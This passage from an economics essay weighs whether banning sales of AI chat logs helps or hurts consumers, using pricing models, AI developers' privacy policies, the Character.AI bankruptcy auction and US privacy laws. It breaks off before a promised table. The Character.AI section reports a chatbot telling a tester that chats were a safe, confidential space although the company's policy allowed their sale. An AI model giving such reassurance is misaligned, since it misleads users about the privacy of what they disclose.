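# Would Banning the Sale of AI Assistant Chat Logs Reduce Welfare?

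## What a sale ban changes and how welfare is counted

A chat log is the stored record of what a person typed or said to an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and what the assistant answered. The company that runs the assistant can use the log itself (first-party use), or it can pass the log, or information drawn from it, to another company that wants it for its own purposes (a third party). A sale ban forbids the company to pass either to a third party in exchange for anything of value, but leaves first-party use lawful. Economists have long studied whether such rules help the people they protect, and there is no general answer. *The Economics of Privacy*, a survey of the theory and evidence by Acquisti, Taylor and Wagman, describes settings where privacy protection raises welfare and settings where it lowers it.

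Suppose a management consultant asks an assistant for help choosing wireless headphones. The consultant mentions flying to clients most weeks, wanting strong noise cancellation on long flights, and having about $300 to spend on a pair that lasts. These details help the assistant choose. Alavi and Nozari (2026) point out in *When Agents Shop for You* that a bare request to buy headphones gives an assistant too little information to shop with.

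With the description, the assistant can skip the gym earbuds and recommend a comfortable over-ear model, and next year it may remember the flights. This is personalisation, which means fitting answers, recommendations or products to what a company knows about a person. The company could also sell the log to an online headphone shop, which might use it to show the consultant a suitable model or to decide what to charge. The shop wouldn't need a stated budget to set its price, since Alavi and Nozari found that an AI model could estimate a buyer's limit from shopping dialogue alone.

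### What the shop can do with the log

That limit is the buyer's willingness to pay, the highest price at which the person would still buy. A shop that knows nothing about individual buyers has to set a uniform price, the same for everyone, but one that knows more can try personalised pricing. The OECD background note *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (2018) defines this form of price discrimination as charging consumers different prices according to their personal characteristics and conduct. The price has to vary with willingness to pay but need not equal it.

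In a made-up example, a shop is the only seller of a headphone that costs it $80 to supply. Its possible customers are 100 consultants who would each pay up to $300, 100 teachers who would each pay up to $200, and 100 students who would each pay up to $120. Consumer surplus is the most each buyer would pay minus the price they paid, added up over all buyers. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the seller's profit.

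| What the shop knows | Prices it sets | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $200 for everyone | $10,000 | $24,000 | $34,000 |
| Each buyer's willingness to pay | $300, $200 and $120 | $0 | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| Who is on a mixed list of all the students, 25 teachers and 25 consultants | $120 on the list, $200 off it | $14,000 | $24,000 | $38,000 |

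If the shop charges everyone the same price, its most profitable price is $200, and the students don't buy. Each student would have paid $40 more than the headphones cost to supply, so $4,000 of possible gain is lost. This is the standard loss from monopoly, and it is the best argument for letting sellers know more about buyers. If the shop learned only who the students were, it could charge them $120 and everyone else $200. The shop's profit would rise and no buyer would be worse off, so the change would be a Pareto improvement.

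Full knowledge also brings the students in, but it takes every dollar of surplus from the consultants on the way.

On the mixed list, the shop makes a $6,000 profit whether it charges $120 to all 150 people or $200 to the 50 who would pay it, so it has no reason to refuse the lower price. If it charges $120, consumers end up with more than they had when the shop knew nothing. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) proves the general result that a monopolist's buyers can be sorted to produce any split of the gains in which consumers get at least zero, the seller gets at least its uniform-price profit, and the total is no more than efficient trade would yield.

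So theory alone can't settle whether selling information about buyers hurts them, but it does hint at the seller's incentives. Bergemann and colleagues note that an internet company selling its data to producers would want to sell as much information as possible, which pushes towards the row where consumers get nothing. Only an assistant company unusually committed to the public good would compile the mixed list.

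### Who sees the sale coming

Some buyers change their behavior because they expect their data to be sold, which the table leaves out. Economists call consumers naive if they do not foresee that a company will sell their data, and sophisticated if they foresee it and act on it. A naive consultant mentions the $300 budget and is later offered a price of $300. A sophisticated one might leave the budget out, or turn down a first offer to look like a reluctant buyer and get better terms later. This strategic withholding gives the assistant less information, so some good purchases never happen.

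Most users are probably closer to the naive end. Acquisti and colleagues conclude that consumers are rarely, if ever, fully aware of the consequences of sharing their data. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 past and current privacy policies from providers of the language models behind these assistants. The policies were about 54% longer than those for ordinary software and required college-level reading. Tao and colleagues also cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of having their conversations train models. That figure is weaker evidence of naivety, because it concerns training rather than sale and some people may not mind.

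A company could try to win over wary users by promising not to sell their chat logs. The promise should reassure them only if the company cannot break it later, which economists call commitment. *Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) models a seller that cannot credibly promise to withhold a valuable record. The seller sells the record once the transaction is over, and sophisticated consumers expect this from the start. A ban supplies the missing commitment. It could even benefit the assistant company, if users talk more freely when they can trust the law instead of having to trust the company.

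### What assistant companies collect and keep

A ban would cover a lot of personal data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that the users it studied disclosed personal data in 18% to 20% of turns when they treated ChatGPT as an assistant or adviser, and in more than 35% when they treated it as a companion. Over time, more of these users shared personal data, and they shared more kinds of it.

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Amazon's written policies did not mention the subject, so the evidence there was a notice in the chat window. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, and for three years if a human reviewer had looked at them. Anthropic kept them for 30 days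 if the user had opted out of training and for five years if not. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. All but Amazon and Anthropic described personalisation that carries over from one conversation to the next. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details from chats before training on them.

These were the policies in 2025, and companies revise them often. Companies also don't fully control when they delete chats. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes a federal court order from May 2025 that required OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including ones users had deleted.

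### What a ban leaves alone

A sale ban stops an assistant from selling its chat logs, but not from using them to personalise its service. The objection that a ban would lock up the data needed for good personalisation confuses the two. Unlike a kilogram of rice, which is gone once eaten, data is what economists call nonrival. As Jones and Tonetti (2019) stress in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, any number of firms can use the same data at once without diminishing it. Under a sale ban, the assistant can still remember that the consultant flies, because it doesn't need the headphone shop to have a copy of the log.

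Nonrivalry is also an argument against the ban. If data can be copied for almost nothing, keeping it inside one company wastes whatever others could have done with it, and Jones and Tonetti argue that sharp legal limits on data use may do more harm than the added privacy does good. Their examples are pooled records that train better software, such as images for diagnosing skin cancer. Chat logs could also be used this way. But their model leaves out firms that use data to charge someone more or refuse them insurance, which is a large part of why people worry about a shop or an insurer holding their chat logs.

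The service may depend less on a stored record than one would guess. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's received neither. People noticed the personalisation but did not rate the personalised chatbots as more useful or more competent. The study covered only relationship advice, though, and in a conversation of 15 to 20 minutes a user can supply most of the relevant context. An assistant that manages someone's shopping for years might benefit far more from memory.

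It is also unclear whether a ban would cover some of the data that chatbots send to other companies. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded where the web traffic went. Seventeen shared information with at least one third party. Three sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets site owners replay what visitors did on the page. All of this can happen without any company selling a log, so how much of the traffic a ban stops would depend on the bill's wording (what counts as value, and whose purposes count). Gemini and Meta AI contacted no third parties. Their traffic stayed with Google and Meta, which run two of the world's largest advertising businesses and can profit from a log without selling it.

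### Four channels

So the ban does not directly restrict first-party personalisation. It can still change what people get and pay through four channels: the assistant's funding, users' willingness to disclose information, prices and matches at other sellers, and harms other than price.

A company that earns money from each log has a reason to keep its assistant cheap and attract more users. Without that income it may charge more or spend less on quality, so Dworczak and colleagues warn against judging a ban as if product prices would stay the same. Similarly, in the model of *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a cap on advertising in an assistant reduces the damage that advertisements do to the answers but also lowers the company's return on quality. In that model, some cap still leaves consumers better off than none. How much these effects matter for log sales depends on how much revenue the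 sales would bring in.

A ban would probably benefit some users by making them more willing to share information with chatbots. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), some participants withheld information to protect their privacy, which limited what they could do with the chatbot. A few used only text because they feared they would reveal more than they intended by voice. If a ban eased such worries, people would say more and get better help. The gain would come only from users who had worried about a sale and who trusted the ban, since users who don't know about sales would talk just as freely without a ban.

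At other sellers the effect could go either way, as the students and the consultants in the table show. In the model of *The Source of Data Value* (2026), where consumers choose whether to disclose, the welfare gains from data come mainly from purchases that would not otherwise have happened. But the price for buyers who stay anonymous can rise, which moves surplus from consumers to the seller. A shop that has read the log may also show the consultant the right headphones first, and a ban would remove that benefit unless the assistant picks them out itself.

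Welfare also includes effects that prices do not reflect. Acquisti and colleagues list discrimination, stigma, blackmail and identity theft among the harms of exposing personal information. Someone who asks an assistant about a lump or a debt has more to lose than someone who asks about headphones. These harms mostly favour a ban, but hiding information from a firm can shift losses onto other people, as when an employer who cannot check applicants hires the wrong one.

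### Whose welfare

Suppose a ban takes the shop in the table from knowing every buyer's limit to knowing none of them. Consumers gain $10,000 and the shop loses $14,000, so total surplus falls by $4,000. People who agree on these facts may call the ban a success if they count only consumers, or a failure if they count firms too. All of the consumers' gain goes to the consultants. The teachers pay $200 either way, and the students, who had been paying exactly what the headphones were worth to them, stop buying and are no worse off. Consumer surplus weights a dollar the same whether it goes to a consultant or a student.

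A sale ban could also affect consumers who don't use assistants. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) builds its analysis on the fact that one person's data helps predict what other people will do. A shop that buys the logs of a few thousand consultants learns something about consultants who have never used an assistant, and can set their prices accordingly. A ban might therefore help non-users while assistant users pay more for their subscriptions.

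For these reasons, each of the eight cases that follow gets three scores, one for assistant users, one for all consumers, and one for consumers and firms together. All three should include non-price harms, which the ordinary formula for surplus omits. Dworczak and colleagues account for them by subtracting from each buyer's gain a privacy loss that grows with how intensively the third party uses the data. If a model has no such term, its consumer score will make the sale look better for consumers than it is.

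## The Character.AI sale and the bills to ban sales of chat logs

Character.AI is a chatbot platform where people invent characters and talk to them, often for weeks. On October 12, 2026, the company behind it filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets. The assets, which included the stored chats of millions of people, went to auction about seven weeks later.

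Character.AI is more a companion than an assistant, so its logs probably contain little about shopping for things like headphones and a lot that people would hate to see sold. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that people disclose more to companions.

### What was for sale

The logs came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), each chat has a link to the user's profile, IP address and possibly other location data, plus a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. Some chats are sexually explicit, and in others people told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts.

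Most of this information would be of little use to a headphone shop but very useful to an insurer, an employer or a blackmailer, so most of the possible harm in this case is unrelated to prices.

Users had some reason to think that nobody would sell these records. The company's privacy policy stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", as Constantin (2026) quotes in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, tested how a chatbot responds when a user asks whether a conversation is private. It described the chat as "a safe, confidential space to share openly". The Trustee called the actual policy "ambiguous" and read it as allowing the sale of at least some chat histories, as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI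 chats*. The company also argued in court that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

These users were naive in the economists' sense, but it is hard to blame them when the product itself had reassured them.

### From the filing to the auction

The company split its assets into two lots. Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the technology. Everything else, including the app, the brand, the AI models and the user accounts, was open to other bidders.

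Within two days, on October 14, state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia then set nine conditions for whoever acquired the platform and its data. On November 5, the company published a template contract for buyers. It included none of the nine conditions, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

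The opening bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI picked it. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the signed contract, which is a good example of what a company will agree to when no rule stops it. Character.AI made promises to the buyer about user consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but they all expired when the sale closed. The deal depended on a court order moving the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and clearing the buyer of liability for anything that had happened between users and chatbots before the closing. The buyer took on no privacy or safety rules for the period after the closing.

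Character.AI closely fits the commitment problem that Dworczak and colleagues model. Before it went bankrupt, it had a reputation to protect and told users it didn't sell their data. After the bankruptcy, its reputation was worth little, and its duty was to raise money for its creditors.

In a bankruptcy, the court can hear from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect customers. The US Trustee and the states both asked for one. Judge Brendan Shannon at first only encouraged the company to consider the idea, but he later ordered the appointment, as Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon's attorney general in *Keeping Kids Safe*. On November 18 the Trustee named Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert.

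Character.AI first asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential, arguing that publicity could expose the backer's investment strategy. It later identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The Trustee and the ombudsman then dropped their objections to the bidder, and the judge approved it as lead bidder, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

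### The objection by 42 attorneys general

In late November the coalition, by then 41 states and the District of Columbia, filed a full objection. Hong (2026) quotes its main legal claims in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The states argued that their laws bar Character.AI from selling users' personal information, particularly chats that users created as minors or that contain sensitive data. They also argued that nobody may transfer the platform itself without the safeguards required by state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws, and that both duties still apply in bankruptcy.

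The states also objected that the contract would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor users' requests to delete their data or opt out of its use. According to the Illinois Attorney General's summary of the complaint, after the closing the buyer could pass the data to an affiliate or to the company's next owner without informing anyone, including the judge. It could also sell the data outright. The states asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, to deny it a $350,000 fee for being outbid, and, at a minimum, to keep children's chats and other sensitive information out of any sale.

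They wanted the same for AI models trained on the sensitive data, and cited as precedents orders by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) explains two of these orders. One, from 2022, required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy data it had collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo program, along with any models built on that data. The other required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to destroy models built on its users' biometric data.

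The complaints about the contract seem stronger than the claim that state law bars the sale. Many state privacy laws make an exception when someone takes over a whole business, as explained below, and the company could argue that it was selling a whole business. But the exception is much harder to defend when the new owner has not agreed to keep any of the old owner's promises.

### The winning bid

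The auction raised the price a great deal. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", the company announced on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million was cash. A venture fund run by Octave wholly owns the buyer, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

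Under the terms of the sale, the buyer does not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. Adults' information moves with the platform so that they can keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories. The company objected to press reports that it was selling user data to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs is acquiring the platform to run it. Character.AI also said the buyer was committed to its existing safety and privacy standards, but named no duty that users could enforce.

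Leaving out the minors is a concession for which the states can fairly claim some credit, but it has two gaps. First, it can protect only minors whom the company has identified as minors, so a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult and got past the age checks may well be treated as an adult in the sale. Second, the sale includes Character.AI's models, which the company says it trains on users' interactions. Jones points out that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has already learned from them, and that personal information can sometimes be recovered from a trained model.

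The sale still needs the judge's approval. The hearing is set for December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to close around December 31. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform.

### Toysmart and the rule that came out of it

A similar dispute arose in 2000, when Toysmart.com, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney, went out of business and advertised its customer database for sale. The database contained customers' names, addresses and shopping preferences, and their children's names and birthdays. Toysmart had promised never to share such information with a third party. The FTC sued in July 2000, arguing that a sale would make that promise deceptive.

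The FTC's settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the database, although people often remember the case as one in which the FTC stopped the sale. Toysmart could sell it only together with the whole website, and only to a company in a related market that agreed to follow Toysmart's privacy policy as its successor. The buyer would need each customer's consent before using the old data in a new way. If no suitable buyer turned up within about a year, Toysmart had to delete the database.

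Orson Swindle, an FTC commissioner, thought even this was too lenient, because a company that promises never to share data should keep that promise. Many state attorneys general also objected. The bankruptcy judge declined to impose conditions before there was a buyer. Nobody ended up using the list, which a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have destroyed in early 2001.

Congress responded to the episode with a general rule in 2005. The rule applies when a bankrupt company has told customers that it will not pass their personal information to outsiders, and the policy is still in effect when the company files. The company may then sell the information only in a way that fits the policy, or with the court's approval. Before approving a sale, the judge must appoint an ombudsman, hold a hearing, weigh the circumstances, and find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws. Much of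 the Character.AI fight was therefore about what the privacy policy meant, because if it allowed the transfer, as the company said, these extra steps weren't required.

The rule sets a procedure under which a judge can approve nearly any sale, but it does push buyers to make promises. The largest recent example is 23andMe, the genetic testing company, which went bankrupt in 2025 with about 13 million customers. A nonprofit led by its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, offered $305 million and agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, including the customer's right to delete an account. White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale* recounts that the auction was reopened. After that and an ombudsman's report, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale over several states' objections. The price, about $23 per customer, also covered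 a research business, so it is a poor measure of what the data alone was worth, but the sale shows that a buyer can accept binding privacy terms and still pay a large sum.

### A buyer that keeps the service running

Destroying Toysmart's list did not hurt its customers, because the shop had closed and they had no use for a record of the toys they had bought. Character.AI is still running, and its users talk to the same characters over long periods. If the judge ordered every log destroyed, the characters would no longer have a record of their past conversations. Adults who had spent months on a story or a friendship would lose it, and many of them never asked for that kind of protection.

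In this case, the log can be more useful to the user if it is transferred than if it is deleted. A sale ban normally leaves personalisation intact, because the assistant keeps its own copy, but not if the assistant company itself is sold. A ban that counted every buyer as a third party would force a failing company to erase its users' histories, or at least to ask millions of people for consent, and many would not reply.

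However, a takeover exception is an obvious loophole. A data broker could set up a shell company, buy a failing chatbot with all its logs, run it for a month and then start selling the logs. Nothing suggests that Octave plans this, but the November contract would have allowed it, and users can't tell in advance which buyers intend to run the chatbot and which intend to sell the logs.

For comparison, the bankrupt Spirit Airlines auctioned its customer data as a separate lot, with identifying details removed. PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026) reports that Google made the winning bid. Google had no interest in running the airline, so the sale could not improve any service passengers were getting from Spirit, and banning it would not have directly harmed them.

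The Toysmart settlement offers a workable way to close the loophole. It let a successor have the data, bound the successor to Toysmart's promises, and required consent for new uses. A sale ban could adopt the same terms, treating the buyer as a first party when it uses the data as the old company was allowed to, and as a third party otherwise.

A new owner could still make money from the logs without selling them, by using the chats to choose which advertisements to show in the app (discussed in a later section). A ban on sales alone would not prevent this, whoever owned the company.

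### What the laws and bills forbid

The closest thing in force to a ban on selling chat logs is Utah's House Bill 452, a 2025 law that covers only mental health chatbots. The law defines these as chatbots that the supplier presents as able to provide therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. The supplier may not sell to or share with third parties a Utah user's identifiable health information or anything the user has typed in. The law makes exceptions for a health care provider who asks with the user's consent, for a health plan when the user requests it, and for contractors who help run the chatbot, provided they follow federal health privacy rules.

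Utah's strictest rules are on advertising. The supplier may not use what a person types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise, or how to present it, though it may still advertise the chatbot itself. An advertisement inside a conversation must be clearly labeled and disclose who is paying for it. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

This law might well cover a Character.AI "therapist", but it would not cover a pirate character on the same platform. It mostly doesn't cover ordinary assistants, even though people often ask them about depression.

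General privacy laws cover every kind of chatbot but are weaker on most points. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people opt out of the sale of their personal information, and it requires a company to get permission before selling the data of anyone it knows to be under 16. Its definition of a sale includes exchanges for "other valuable consideration" as well as money, so it is broader than the promise in Character.AI's privacy policy. The definition excludes transfers in a merger or bankruptcy if the new owner takes control of the business and uses the data consistently with the law. The new owner must also respect opt-outs users made before the takeover.

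Maryland's law is stricter. Since October 2025, its Online Data Privacy Act has barred the companies it covers from selling sensitive data, even with consent. Sensitive data includes information about a person's health, sex life and religion, so the ban would cover a large part of any AI companion's chat logs. Like California, Maryland does not count a takeover as a sale.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Mary Gay Scanlon have sponsored the Health and Location Data Protection Act, which Warren first introduced in 2022. The 2022 version would forbid data brokers to sell, share or otherwise transfer health and location data. It defines brokers broadly enough to include companies that sell data collected from their own users. People could still authorise disclosures themselves. The FTC, state attorneys general and injured individuals could sue.

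| Rule | Sale | Sharing | Advertising | Profiling | Training | Company takeover | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah House Bill 452 (mental health chatbots only) | Banned | Banned, with narrow exceptions | User's words may not target it | Restricted only for advertising | Not covered | No stated exception | In force since May 2025 |
| Maryland Online Data Privacy Act | Banned for sensitive data, opt-out for the rest | Sensitive data only if strictly necessary for the service | Opt-out, banned for known minors | Opt-out for important automated decisions | No specific rule | Not counted as a sale | In force since October 2025 |
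| California Consumer Privacy Act | Opt-out, opt-in under 16 | Same, for advertising across different services | Covered through sharing | Some rules on automated decisions | No specific rule | Not counted as a sale if use stays consistent | In force since 2020 |
| Health and Location Data Protection Act (2022 text) | Banned for health and location data | Banned for the same data | Only if data changes hands | Not covered | Not covered in-house | No stated exception | Bill in Congress |
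| US Bankruptcy Code, 2005 amendment | Must fit the privacy policy or win court approval | Covers sales and leases only | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Same test as any sale | In force |

The People-First Chatbot Bill, a model text for state legislatures, directly covers chatbots and their logs, and bills in Louisiana and New Jersey follow it. The attorneys general of both states also signed the objection to the Character.AI sale. These bills are the closest match to the sale ban that the following sections analyse, and the Character.AI case is a good test of their wording. If a bill bans sales but doesn't mention takeovers, a judge would have to decide whether Smirks and Pangs is a third party. If it exempts takeovers, it needs a clause binding the new owner, or the exemption would defeat the ban. Unless the bill also covers information drawn from logs, a company could sell a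 model trained on the chats while keeping the chats.

New York, Connecticut, California and Colorado have passed other chatbot laws that take effect in January 2027, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. If the sale closes on schedule, the new owner will have about a day to prepare for them.

### The arguments for and against

Warren introduced the 2022 bill while the Supreme Court was preparing to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, and argued that brokers could sell records of the movements and health searches of people seeking abortions. In *What the therapist bot heard*, Rijo (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America similarly warned the bankruptcy judge in a letter that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit what people had told the therapist characters. Both warnings concern buyers the person has never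 heard of, who have no reason to treat them well.

The other main argument is about consent. Madeline Pendley, a lawyer who has represented plaintiffs against the gaming platform Roblox, told Giella that no child can meaningfully consent to such a sale. That is surely right about children but less clearly true of adults. Utah and Maryland have in effect decided that, for some kinds of information, an adult's consent shouldn't count either. I think they have a point, given how few people read privacy policies, but this approach overrides adults who know exactly what is being sold and don't mind.

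The first argument against a ban is that, if it lowers the price of a failed company's assets, creditors recover less. When the company faces lawsuits, those creditors can include people it has harmed. TechSpot notes that many AI startups hold large stores of conversations and are burning cash, so the issue will come up again. Investors who expect to recover less from a failure may also invest less at the start, which could leave users with fewer or more expensive assistants.

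The winning bid of $32 million comes to about $1.70 for each of the roughly 19 million US accounts that don't belong to minors, and it paid for the app, the brand and the models as well as the logs. The right to resell someone's chats was therefore probably worth less than $1.70 to the bidders. This is a rough figure from a distressed sale that a coalition of states opposed in court, and a healthy company could charge more. But it is a small sum compared with the harm of a stranger reading what someone told a "therapist" about suicide.

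### How a ban scores in this case

Whether a ban would reduce welfare depends heavily on its terms. A ban with no exception for takeovers might do Character.AI's adult users more harm than good, since they could lose their chat histories to prevent a resale that may never happen. A ban that lets a successor take over the logs but holds it to the old promises is clearly better for them than the November contract, because they keep the characters and gain a protection they wrongly believed they already had.

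The score is also positive for consumers as a whole, though most of the gain goes to the same people. Those who never used Character.AI would benefit from a ban only if a later buyer would otherwise have used the logs to draw conclusions about people like them.

If firms count too, the creditors and the buyer lose something from a ban, though judging by the $1.70, not much. The ban would lower overall welfare only if users gained less than that on average. Plenty of users wouldn't care about a resale, but those who confided in a therapist character would probably care a great deal, and it doesn't take many of them to raise the average. So all three scores favor a ban here, provided it has the successor clause.

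## A shop that sells its customer list: Taylor's model of 2004

Prices hardly came into the Character.AI case, but they are the main concern with headphones. Few people mind a shop knowing that they want noise cancellation, but they would mind paying more because of it. Taylor (2004) modelled that worry in *Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information*. In 2000, Amazon had sold the same DVDs at prices up to 40% apart, depending on what customers had bought before. After complaints, it apologised and gave refunds to 6,896 people.

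Curtis Taylor, an economist at Duke University, compares allowing a shop to sell its customer list to another shop with banning the sale. The list records only whether each person bought. A chat log holds far more, but this one fact is enough for a ban to help consumers in some cases and hurt them in others.

### Two shops and one list

Suppose one shop is the only seller of a sleep mask and another is the only seller of a neck pillow. For simplicity, both goods cost nothing to make. Each customer wants at most one of each good and puts either a high or a low value on each. In Taylor's model, every customer has a hidden taste parameter, λ (lambda), which is the probability that they put the high value on a good of this kind. In this example, λ might reflect how often someone flies overnight.

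Each customer's two values are separate draws with the same probability λ of being high, but neither shop can see λ. If a customer values the mask highly, λ is probably high, so the customer probably values the pillow highly too.

If λ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it averages 1/2, so half of all customers value the mask highly. A person values both goods highly with probability λ², which averages 1/3. So out of every 18 customers, 6 value both goods highly, 3 value only the mask highly, 3 only the pillow, and 6 neither. Two-thirds of the people who value the mask highly also value the pillow highly, compared with one-third of everyone else, and the list is worth something only because of this difference.

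The mask shop first posts one price, and customers buy or refuse. If the law allows it, the mask shop then offers the pillow shop the list of who bought, at a take-it-or-leave-it price. With the list, the pillow shop can charge buyers and non-buyers different prices instead of charging everyone the same. Taylor calls the version with no sale the "confidential regime", which is equivalent to a sale ban.

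In the example below, the high value is $10 and the low value is $4, $4.50 or $5.40. A shop that cannot tell its customers apart does best either to charge $10 and sell only to people with the high value, or to charge the low value and sell to everyone. Charging $10 brings in $90 from 9 customers. Selling to all 18 brings in $72 if the low value is $4 and $81 if it is $4.50, so under a ban both shops charge $10 in these two cases. If the low value is $5.40, selling to everyone brings in $97.20, so under a ban both shops charge $5.40 and everyone buys.

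### Customers who don't see the sale coming

Naive customers buy the mask whenever it is worth its price to them. With a low value of $4, the mask shop charges $10 and sells to 9 people, exactly as it would under a ban, but now it also has a list to sell. Of the 9 people on the list, 6 value the pillow at $10, so the pillow shop charges them $10 and takes $60. Of the 9 who aren't on it, only 3 do, so the pillow shop does better charging them $4 and taking $36. Its total is $96, compared with $90 without the list, so the list is worth $6 to it, and the mask shop charges that much.

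Allowing this sale is a Pareto improvement, because some people gain and nobody loses. Under a ban, the pillow shop would have charged everyone $10. With the list, the 3 people who love only the pillow get it for $4 and gain $6 each, and the 6 who love neither good buy a pillow for exactly what it is worth to them. The 3 who love only the mask go without a pillow because the list makes them look like pillow lovers, but they would have gone without under the ban too. The list helps in the same way as when the headphone shop learned who the students were.

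At $5.40 the outcome is much worse. If the mask shop couldn't sell its list, it would charge $5.40 and sell to all 18 people. But the pillow shop learns nothing from a list with everybody on it, so to make the list worth buying, the mask shop has to set a price that some people refuse. If it charges $10, it gives up $7.20 in mask sales but gets a list worth $11.40, because the pillow shop can now take in $108.60 instead of $97.20. The mask shop therefore raises its price by $4.60 just to find out who will pay the higher price. Taylor calls this an experimental price.

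The mask shop gains $4.20, and the customers lose $69 in total. Nine people go without a mask, and the nine who buy one pay $4.60 more for it. Six of those buyers also pay $4.60 more for the pillow because they bought the mask.

Taylor gives a general condition for the price rise. The mask shop charges the high price when the low value, as a fraction of the high value, is below

(E[λ] + E[λ²]) / (1 + E[λ]),

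where E stands for the average over all customers. With λ spread evenly this is 5/9, or a low value of about $5.56. Below $5 the mask shop would have charged $10 anyway, so the list changes only the price of pillows, and for the better. Between $5 and $5.56 the list itself causes the price rise. Above that, the shop would lose too much on masks, so it leaves the price low and has no useful list to sell.

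### Customers who do

Sophisticated customers know that the pillow shop will see whether they bought a mask. If the low value is again $4 and all 9 mask lovers buy at $10, the pillow shop will charge mask buyers $10 and everyone else $4. A customer who loves both goods gains nothing from a $10 mask, but can save $6 on the pillow by not buying the mask. That customer is better off refusing at any mask price above $4, because the pillow discount is then bigger than the gain from the mask. So all 6 people who love both would refuse.

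But that can't last either. If all 6 refuse, the only people on the list are the 3 who love the mask and don't care much for the pillow, so the pillow shop would charge them $4. Buying a mask would then get you a cheap pillow, so all 6 would want to buy a mask.

The model's equilibrium is in between, with just enough people refusing that the pillow shop gains nothing by treating the two groups differently. If the low value is $4, 1 of the 6 refuses. The group without masks then has 10 people, 4 of whom would pay $10 for a pillow. The shop earns $40 from this group whether it charges $10 and sells to those 4 or charges $4 and sells to all 10. It has no reason to offer a discount, so it charges everyone $10 and the list is worth nothing to it.

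In Taylor's formula, the share who refuse equals the value the list would have if nobody refused, divided by the total that the people who love both goods could save on pillows. Here that is $6 / (6 × $6), or one-sixth.

The person who refuses the $10 mask doesn't even get a cheaper pillow. The mask costs nothing to make, so this strategic withholding prevents a worthwhile sale and leaves nobody better off.

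When the low value is $4.50, selling the list does some good. If the mask shop charged $10, the list would be more valuable, so more people would refuse to buy, about 32% of those who love both goods. The shop would sell to only about 7 people in 18 and take in about $71. Selling to everyone at $4.50 brings in $81, so the shop cuts its price by more than half. Everyone then buys a mask, so the list includes everybody and is worthless again, and the pillow shop charges $10. The 9 mask lovers gain $5.50 each because the threat of refusals has forced the price down. The mask shop switches to the lower price when the low value reaches about $4.23.

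When the low value is $5.40, both shops charge $5.40 whether or not selling the list is legal. Raising the mask price to make the list informative was worth $4.20 with naive customers, but sophisticated customers would make the list uninformative.

The table gives total surplus per customer, counting both goods, with the part that goes to consumers in brackets.

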